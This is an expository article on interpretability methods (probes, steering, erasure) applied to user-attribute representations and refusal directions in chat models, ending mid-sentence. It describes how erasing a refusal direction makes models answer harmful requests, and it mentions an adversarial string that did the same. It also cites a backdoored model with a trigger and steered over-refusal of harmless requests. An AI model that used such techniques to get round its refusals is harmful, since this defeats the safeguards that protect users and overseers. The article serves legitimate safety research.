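# Internal representations of users, harmfulness and refusal in language models

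## How researchers read and test concepts inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant by training it further, and much of that training aims to make the assistant serve its user and decline requests that would cause harm. Both aims seem to require concepts, because the assistant needs some internal quantity that differs between harmful and harmless requests to decline harmful ones reliably, including ones unlike any in its training. It also needs a quantity that differs between users in order to adapt to them.

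Researchers can test whether a given model contains such concepts, because anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes. It is harder to tell whether a concept would survive changes to the model, and developers keep training their models on new data, adapting them to new tasks and replacing them with larger ones. Concept persistence means that a concept that guides a model's behaviour, such as harm, can still be read and still guides behaviour after such a change. Assessing it requires a way to find a concept and check that it is real. The basic methods for doing this are simple enough to work through by hand.

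### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token it holds a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, which researchers call the token's hidden state or activation. The list starts out as an embedding, a fixed entry that the model has learned for that token whatever the context. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

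$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of the token at position $t$ after layer $l$. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from this token and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so at any layer it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this running sum as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

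In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state of the tenth token can therefore carry information from the first nine but not from the eleventh. To study how a model represents a whole request, a researcher has to read the hidden state at the request's last token or a later one.

No single number in the running sum has a special role, because one could rotate the axes of the whole space and leave the relevant computation intact. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to correspond to one particular number, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed vectors that can point anywhere in the space. Many of them also suspect that models represent far more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the superposition hypothesis, as unproven. If it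 is right, altering a hidden state along one concept's direction will also disturb other concepts a little.

### The chat template

Chat software wraps each user instruction in a chat template before the model receives it. The template's fixed formatting tokens mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply "post-instruction tokens" in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

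Researchers therefore have two natural places to read the model's hidden state: the last token of the instruction and the last token before the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the entire instruction, but the model predicts something different at each. At the last instruction token, it predicts a formatting token that is always the same, which takes no knowledge of what the user wants. At the last token before the reply, it predicts the first word of the answer, perhaps "Sure" or "Sorry", so the hidden state there must contain the information that determines that choice. By that point, the model has also run all its layers again at each formatting token, with attention reaching back to the instruction.

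In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models the same harmful instructions with and without the post-instruction tokens, which are the formatting tokens that follow the instruction in the prompt. Without these tokens, the refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent for Llama-3-Instruct-8B, from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama-2-Chat-7B, and from 98.0 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Some of the refusal therefore seems to form only at the formatting tokens. But a prompt with part of its template missing also differs from the prompts these models saw in their assistant training, and that unfamiliarity alone could account for part of the drop.

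### Finding a direction and intervening on it

Take a neutral property: whether a text is in French. A researcher runs a batch of French texts and a batch of English texts through the model and records the hidden state of each at one chosen layer and position. The simplest way to get a direction from these records is the difference in means:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{French}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{English})$$

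The score of a new text along that direction is its projection, $s = (h \cdot v)/\lVert v \rVert$. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$.

A linear probe gets its direction by training. It is a small classifier of the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as the probability that the text is French. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probe makes as few errors as possible on the labelled texts. The difference in means depends only on the two averages, while a probe can tilt towards whatever best separates the examples it happens to have.

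To compare two directions $a$ and $b$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The remaining two operations change the hidden state while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction, and erasure (papers often call it ablation) removes the component along it:

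$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Now suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, and that four labelled texts gave the values below.

| Text | Hidden state | Score along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| French A | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| French B | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| English A | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| English B | (0, 2) | 1.2 |
| New text | (1, 7) | 5.0 |

The French average is (5, 4) and the English average is (1, 1), so $v$ = (4, 3), with length 5. The averages score 6.4 and 1.4, and their midpoint is 3.9. The new text scores (4×1 + 3×7)/5 = 5.0, above the midpoint, so it counts as French. A probe with the same direction at length 1, $w$ = (0.8, 0.6), and offset $b$ = −3.9 would give the text a probability of about 0.75 of being French. The cosine between the new text's hidden state and $v$ is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

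To steer English A towards French, researchers add $v$ once, which changes (2, 0) to (6, 3) and raises the score from 1.6 to 6.6. Adding $v$ always raises the score, so the rise is not evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. To test that, researchers let the model continue computing from the altered state. If it now continues the text in French, the direction has some influence on the language it writes.

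Erasing the component from the new text turns (1, 7) into (−3, 4), which scores exactly 0, and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The average English text scores 1.4, so a score of 0 puts the text further from French than ordinary English is. If the model's behaviour changes, the researcher cannot immediately tell whether the model lost the information about language or received an unusually strong signal for "not French". This is one reason to set the component to its average over many texts instead of to zero.

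Two dimensions mislead about cosine similarity. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors picked at random are nearly perpendicular: with 4,096 numbers, the cosine between random vectors typically differs from 0 by only about 0.016. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this observation weakened earlier claims to have found a meaningful geometry in perpendicular concept directions. A cosine near 0 is simply what unrelated vectors give, and a cosine of 0.3, which looks small, is far above chance. (How far is hard to say exactly, because real hidden states do not spread evenly over all dimensions.)

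### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis is that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, and the weak version is that it represents some features this way.

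The strong claim has clear counterexamples. Researchers have found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. A single direction can't capture the circle of days, because the week wraps around from Sunday to Monday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for the kind of network used in today's language models, but defends directions as an approximation that often works.

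The weak version, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can reply to each failure that this feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of test texts. They describe a study that shows how much the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues probed the hidden states of a small existing network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The network did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers had tried first. A failed probe can therefore mean that the concept is absent, that it is represented nonlinearly, or that the network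 uses different categories from the person who wrote the labels.

Mathematical arguments for expecting linear structure cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find that probes and steering work best in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem. Results on one layer are weak support for methods applied to another. The word "linear" also covers several ideas. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that classes which a flat boundary can separate need not share a consistent direction that could be used for steering, so an accurate probe does not guarantee that an intervention will work.

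### Decoding, use and the right label

If a probe recovers French from the hidden states, researchers still need different evidence for each of three claims: that the model represents French, that it relies on that representation, and that it keeps the representation along the direction the probe found.

The easiest claim to support is that the property can be decoded, but high accuracy is not enough to establish it. A flexible probe can learn patterns of its own, so Hewitt and Liang proposed retraining it on randomly assigned labels and counting only the accuracy above that control. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw score has no fixed meaning without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple inputs, such as the text alone, already predict the property, and the ceiling is how well anything could predict it from the full input. He tested this on small networks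 trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When he moved them to a different kind of data, the probe's score (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling before the move and 82 percent after, so the score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had deteriorated. Comparisons of probe scores between two models, or between two versions of one model, can mislead in the same way.

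A probe can decode information from a hidden state even if no later layer uses it, so evidence of use has to come from interventions such as steering and erasure. Steering tests whether changing the hidden state along a direction is enough to shift behaviour, while erasure tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. Barez and colleagues score dependence as the share of performance lost after erasure. If a model answers 80 percent of French questions in French before erasure and 20 percent after, the score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.

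That figure needs a comparison, because disturbing a network in any way may damage it. As a control, researchers usually repeat the intervention with random directions, matching the size of the vector when they steer. If erasing a random direction also brought French answers down to 20 percent, the 0.75 would not be evidence about French in particular. Random directions are a lenient control, however, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model computes with and so usually does little harm. For a more demanding test, researchers can use the direction of another real concept as the comparison, and also check that erasing "French" leaves unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, intact. Barez and colleagues call this last property specificity.

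If erasing a concept's direction leaves behaviour unchanged, that is also weak evidence that the model does not use the concept, since it may hold the same information along other directions. Researchers can train a new probe on the erased states, erase what it finds and repeat until no linear probe succeeds, though each round risks removing other information. Strong enough steering may change behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, so a successful test shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not how the model ordinarily produces it.

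A direction may not represent the concept researchers name it after. A direction computed from French and English texts captures whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the French texts came from newspapers and the English texts from chat forums, the direction may track formality. It would still pass the earlier tests, because a probe could decode it and steering along it could change what the model writes. Even near-perfect detection does not rule this out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt set off. A direction computed from short yes-or-no exchanges about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups being so far apart that many directions would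 have separated them. The result is therefore poor evidence that the direction represented danger.

Researchers check a label by testing cases where one possible meaning applies and the others don't. To check the label "French", for example, they can use casual French, formal English and Italian newspapers, which separate the language from formality and newspaper style. Such cases take some effort to find for harm and refusal, because the two nearly always occur together in a well-behaved assistant. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in 13 chat models to a single direction in each. They computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and accept nearly all of the harmless ones, so researchers cannot tell from the subtraction alone whether the direction represents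 "this is harmful" or "decline this".

Zhao and colleagues built a test to distinguish a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. They followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, worded so that "No" was both the correct answer and the model's way of refusing. Steering the model towards "harmful" should then push the answer towards "Yes", while steering it towards "refuse" should keep it at "No". They extracted one direction at the last instruction token and another at the last token before the reply, and the two had opposite effects in this test.

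## What models encode about a user's attributes

A model's user representation is the information its hidden states encode about the person it is talking to, whether or not that information is accurate. These representations are hard to isolate for the same reason that harmfulness is hard to separate from refusal, which is that the attribute a researcher wants to find nearly always occurs together with a simpler feature. Wealthy users mention expensive things, so a direction that separates wealthy users from poor ones may only detect mentions of expensive things. Telling the two apart matters for refusal as well as personalised advice, because the user intent a model encodes also affects whether it refuses.

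### Four attributes in one model

Much of the later work starts from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show people, next to the chat window, what the chatbot had registered about them, and they chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their chatbot was Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. (They studied no other model, and how similar user representations are between models is a separate question.)

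Training a probe requires conversations with labelled users. Few existed, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write them. A typical instruction asked for a conversation between an assistant and a male user, and told the model to make sure it reflected the user's gender. This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 classify the users from the text. It agreed with the intended label in 88 percent of the conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but it could rarely determine education unless the user stated it.

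Chen and colleagues then trained two sets of linear probes on hidden states from different token positions. For the reading probes, they added the beginning of a sentence after the user's last message, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the hidden state at its last token. For the control probes, so called because they were meant for steering, they added nothing and recorded the hidden state at the end of the user's message. The added sentence effectively prompts the model to guess, so the hidden state there may contain a guess that the model would not have formed while answering a question about flights. The hidden state at the end of the user's message is closer to the one from which the model produces its ordinary reply.

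On unseen conversations, the reading probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time and the control probes 91 to 96 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that the reading probes generally became more accurate with depth in the network, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because the last token of the added sentence is the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so its hidden state contains nothing about the user until attention adds information from earlier tokens. Accuracy would rise with depth even if attention added only the user's words.

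### What the wording alone predicts

If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the socioeconomic probe classifies the user as wealthy. The hidden state may represent a wealthy user, or it may only represent a word associated with wealth. Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the dashboard study, described these two possibilities in a talk as "a world model" and "a word model".

Garg tested how well the wording of a conversation predicts a user's attributes without a language model. He trained a simple classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, using single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters, with rarer ones weighted more heavily. The classifier had no prior information about what any word means. It predicted the four attributes with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98.

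| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone (95% interval) | Wording alone, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for wording alone, and every control probe scores below the wording classifier. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's.

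The wording score is the floor in Garg's scheme of floors and ceilings. As shares of the variation in the attribute $T$, with $O$ for the simple inputs and $I$ for everything the model received, the two are:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)} \qquad\qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The distance between them, $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$, is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the model adds something to the simple inputs. The normalised score is the part of that range which the probe covers:

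$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

where $R_H^2$ is the probe's own score. For categories such as gender, Garg puts accuracies in place of these shares. He has no way to estimate how well a perfect reader could label the conversations, so he sets the ceiling to 1. With the rounded figures for gender,

$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = \frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.25$$

and Garg's published value is 0.27. It would be tempting to conclude that the probe recovers about a quarter of what the wording leaves unexplained. But with so little headroom the fraction is very unstable. If the floor were at the bottom of its interval, 0.89, the same probe would score 0.45, and at the top, 0.94, it would score 0. The two points between probe and floor amount to about ten of the 480 conversations on which Chen and colleagues validated the gender probes. Garg reports 0.11 for age, 0.14 for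 socioeconomic status and −0.24 for education, and he relies on the plain comparison of accuracies instead.

The floor is only an estimate. A better text classifier would raise it and lower $U$, while a ceiling below 1 would raise any positive $U$. Garg's classifier reached 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's turns alone, so it did not need the assistant's replies. Its accuracy fell when he tested it on conversations from the other writer model, and he concludes that part of the cue is the writer model's style. For gender this explanation seems doubtful, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations also reached only 0.77. Those conversations may reveal gender less clearly, or there may be too few of them to learn from.

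Some probes do outperform a wording classifier when compared by the same method. In an earlier study of whether models represent the truth of a statement, researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.97. Garg trained and tested his wording classifier in the same way, and it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Words learned from number comparisons are useless for judging translations, so the probes had plenty of room to outperform the classifier.

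Chen and colleagues asked for the user's attribute to show in the text of the dashboard conversations, so a probe could score 0.97 whether the model represents a user's wealth or merely passes on the user's words. Garg therefore concludes that the accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

### Stated identity against stereotype

One way to make a probe's test harder is to train the probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) did this with 14,000 conversations in which all the user's messages came from fixed templates. The user opens with a greeting that may state an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old..."). Six rounds of questions follow, each mentioning a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Some of these items are neutral, such as bread, and others are stereotypical of a group,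 such as miso soup for Asian users. The study covered 13 groups and three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on the greetings alone, with an extra class for "no information". The probes reached 100 percent accuracy on the greetings, but this means little because the greetings contain the answer. Later turns are a more informative test, because a probe that had learned only the wording of the greetings would have no basis for predicting the race of a user who never stated it but asked about miso soup.

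For Gemma, the probe labelled the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, against 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. But when the user asked directly, with "What is my race?" or a similar question about another attribute, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of its answers. The stereotype sometimes did affect responses to indirect requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian items, Llama answered a request for a story about a festival from "my culture" with one that included Korean street food and K-pop.

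In another set of conversations, the stereotypes contradicted what the user had said in the greeting. Stating an identity mostly made the models less susceptible to stereotypes than when the user had stated none, but Gemma was still easily misled. It failed consistently for users who had introduced themselves as non-binary or white, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In those cases the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 percent of conversations and the stated group in 24 to 39 percent. Llama retained most stated attributes but did not reliably retain gender, which the probe got wrong up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma's replies were also affected, and the share of answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

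This is better evidence than accuracy on the dashboard conversations, because it shows that talk of miso soup moves the hidden state towards where "I am Asian" would have put it. It still doesn't show that the model represents the user. A language model learns which things people mention together, so the hidden state may encode Asian culture as a topic of the conversation rather than an attribute of the user. The probes also made errors that no stereotype explains. In neutral conversations where users had not given an age, they increasingly classed users of Llama and Gemma as children. Probes trained on openly stated attributes also do poorly on natural conversations.

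Evidence from models' replies is mixed on whether they respond to a user attribute in much the same way however they learned it, as one might expect if they stored the attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways, partly because each cue also carries other linguistic properties. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, gave open models the same user details either as a written profile or through a dialogue about careers, then asked them 18 questions from a survey of workplace values. Most models changed their answers with the user's age and education. Smaller models' answers were less consistent between the two formats, and those of a model trained for step-by-step reasoning were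 the most consistent.

### Real users and the model's own guess

Chen and colleagues also tried their dashboard on 19 people, who asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average, which surprised several participants. This accuracy is less impressive because a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored about 86 percent. All 19 participants had a degree, 11 were women, and 17 were between 18 and 34. The 86 percent figure assumes that neither of the two older participants was over 64.

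Chen and colleagues saw several cases where the probe was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's replies. For example, it classed one man as a woman, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses to him. These cases suggest that a user representation shouldn't be judged by whether it is true of the user.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, use a different standard, the "revealed belief". They append follow-up requests to a conversation whose answers depend on the attribute. For nationality, one request asks where to renew a driving licence, and an answer that names an office in Tokyo implies a user in Japan. A second model estimates which attribute value each answer presupposes, and the average over answers is the revealed belief. The value that researchers read from a proposed user representation in the hidden states must match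 the revealed belief, and changing that representation must change the answers.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained a single decoder instead of a separate probe for each attribute. They used the method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which fine-tunes one language model to answer plain-language questions about another's activations. They trained the decoder on up to about 109,000 prompts, each with a system prompt (background instructions that the user does not write) that revealed one of 74 attributes. They kept six more attributes, including gender, out of the training data. They then tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves.

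For gender, the decoder matched the participants' own answers 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. It matched the belief revealed in the model's replies 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the participants' true gender did. The decoder therefore agreed with the model's replies more often than with the facts, as one would hope if the model has a representation of its user. But the decoder is also a language model with its own associations, and it could make the same stereotyped guess from whatever words it recovers from the hidden states.

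The result is also very narrow. Choi and colleagues could obtain usable revealed beliefs from PRISM only for gender in Llama 3.1 8B, because most follow-up requests were themselves biased. When they asked Llama for a story about the user, for instance, the main character was nearly always a woman. The 61 percent is also far below the 94 percent that the gender probe reached on conversations written to display gender.

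### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat to test whether it uses the user attributes that probes find, which a text classifier cannot show. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. While the model answered, they added the control probe's direction to its hidden states in layers 20 to 29. They did this once for each of two opposite values, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then had to match each reply to its value. The success rate with the control probes was 1.00 for age, 0.93 for gender, 1.00 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

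Pushes of the same size along the reading probes' directions reached 0.90, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93. The probes that were slightly better at decoding were therefore worse at changing behaviour, which is another reason not to rank representations by probe accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes are better at changing behaviour because they learned from hidden states in which the model was preparing to carry out many different requests.

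Some of the changes affected the content of the replies as well as their tone. The chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After its representation of the user was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. When a participant in the user study made the same adjustment, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. The written conversation had not changed, so the difference in the replies came from the hidden states.

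This answers part of Garg's objection, because the directions influence what the model writes. But they come from the same conversations as the probes and have the same confusion. A direction that represented "cheap travel" would also remove the direct flights, and GPT-4 would rightly match the reply to the poorer user. Neplenbroek and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. As they steered more strongly, the replies mentioned the user's group more and more, until they contained only its name. The direction seems to promote words for the group, at least at that strength.

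Steering at moderate strength worked as intended when stereotypes contradicted the group stated in the user's greeting, but not when the user had stated nothing. In the first case, after steering towards the stated group, that group's name was the most likely of the alternatives by the end of over 77 percent of conversations. In the second case, after steering towards "no information", the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Either the models have no usable state for an unknown user, or the stereotypes act through something that the probe doesn't detect.

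Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and control. A decoder that used a single middle layer was often good enough for reading, but steering worked reliably only with one that used all layers at once. Their strongest evidence comes from a different kind of edit, which they chose using circuit tracing, a method for finding which internal components produce an output. The decoder predicted how these edits would change the model's replies, although it had not been trained on such edits. The conversation was the same before and after each edit, so the decoder must have been responding to changes in the hidden states.

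### Erasing the effect of a cue

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, approached the question from the other end, by measuring what a cue does to the hidden state and then removing it. They built pairs of five-turn conversations that matched in topic and differed only in whether the user dropped hints of a race, gender or age. Each ended with the same request for five films. For each pair they computed

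$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{request}} \rVert}$$

where $h_{\text{request}}$ is the hidden state when the model sees only the request. They averaged $s$ over the layers that carried the cue's effect, which they had found by copying hidden states from one conversation of a pair into the other.

Across 50 pairs per group and five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a larger $s$ often accompanied a larger change in the recommended films. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For white cues it was at most 0.34, and those cues did not significantly change the recommendations in any model. The correlation alone is little evidence of how models represent users. A model computes its answer from its hidden states, so a bigger difference in the layers that matter should produce a bigger difference in the answer, whatever the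 cue means.

For the erasure test, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for each kind of cue into one direction and removed that direction while the model wrote its recommendations. In Qwen3-8B, the share of films that GPT-4o had tagged as associated with the cued race fell by 0.128 when the user also hinted at an age, and by 0.092 when the user also hinted at a gender. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.001. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points. Measured by the distance between plot descriptions, removing the direction in Qwen3-8B had up to 9.2 times the effect of telling it to ignore demographics.

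These figures come from a setting that subtracts the component five times over, leaving it at minus four times its original size, which is closer to steering hard in the opposite direction than to deletion. The effect was also hard to confine to one attribute. Across 18 combinations of model and attribute, each at the strength that worked best, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. The effect was most selective in Mistral 7B, where erasing the gender direction lowered the gendered share of films by 0.169 and changed the racial share by 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, erasing race also reduced the effect of age.

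Yan and colleagues also studied conversations that contained hints of two attributes, such as race and gender. They could reconstruct most of the change these hints caused in the hidden state by combining the changes that each set of hints caused separately in the same conversation. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. The fit fell to 0.095 when they took the separate changes from a different conversation with hints of the same groups. Most of what a cue adds therefore seems specific to the conversation, as one would expect if it mainly reflected the cue's topic. A smaller component that the conversations share could still represent the user, and the averaged direction was an attempt to isolate it.

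Yan and colleagues say their design does not distinguish a demographic representation from the model simply continuing the topic it was given. Researchers could separate the two by keeping most of the wording and changing whom it describes. "I own a Rolls-Royce" and "My employer owns a Rolls-Royce" share a topic and nearly all their words, but only the first implies that the user is rich. If a direction distinguished such pairs, and steering along it changed the model's advice to the user, it would be much harder to explain as a representation of words.

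## How refusal is represented

Refusal is easier to study than a model's view of its user, because the reply shows whether the model refused. The best-known result is that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. In later experiments, one direction could also be enough to control refusal, but refusal took up several dimensions of the hidden state, and different reasons for refusing had different directions.

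### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example replies and others from preferences between replies. In a test on 100 harmful instructions, erasing the difference-in-means direction made the models refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Steering along it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

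Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" means that the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests when the component along the direction is removed. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Neither word implies that the direction is unique, since a second direction could also be sufficient, or could also be necessary if refusal depended on both.

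In some models, whether the direction was necessary for refusal depended on the prompt. On another set of 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction led three Llama-2 models to give harmful answers 61 to 80 percent of the time. With Llama-2's standard safety instructions in the prompt, the figure was only 4 to 23 percent, so the instructions apparently enabled these models to refuse without the direction. For three Qwen models, including their standard prompt made little difference.

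Erasure hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. It did lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Many TruthfulQA questions are about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

A little evidence suggests that the direction also matters when nobody intervenes on the hidden states. Arditi and colleagues found one meaningless string of text that made one model, Qwen 1.8B, comply with harmful requests. The string lowered the component along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. They describe their work as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. Other researchers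 have since traced harm to a separate direction.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions that control refusal. They adjusted a vector by optimisation, rather than subtracting averages, until it met two requirements. Adding more of it to the model's activations had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

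They then looked for whole regions in which every direction met these requirements. They call such a region a concept cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\}$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ are perpendicular to one another, and the definition excludes the zero vector. With two vectors, the cone is the wedge between two arrows at a right angle, and with three it is shaped like the corner of a room. The multiples cannot be negative, because a negative multiple could make refusal less likely.

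Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and erased them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions had little effect, especially in the smaller models. One possible reason for this difference is that larger models have more dimensions in each hidden state. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

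A cone of working directions does not by itself show that refusal has several dimensions. Suppose that later layers respond only to one direction, $u$, and that a researcher intervenes along another, $d$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is $c$. If the hidden state has a score of $a$ along $u$ and no other component that overlaps with $d$, the interventions change that score as follows:

$$\text{steering: } a \to a + \alpha c \qquad\qquad \text{erasure: } a \to a\,(1 - c^2)$$

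Five perpendicular directions can't all have a cosine above 0.45 with $u$. At 0.45, steering a little more than twice as hard can make up for the poor alignment, so the steering results from a cone are compatible with a single underlying direction. Erasure can't be strengthened in this way, and it would remove only a fifth of the score. The erasure results are therefore better evidence of several dimensions, unless losing a fifth of the score is enough to stop a refusal.

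### When two directions are independent

Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. Erasing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. For example, a layer that adds the first number to the second turns the hidden state (3, 1, 10) into (3, 4, 10), which has a cosine of 0.36 with the second axis. If a researcher sets the first number to zero before that layer, the result is (0, 1, 10) and the cosine drops to 0.10.

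Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and erasing either of the two changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

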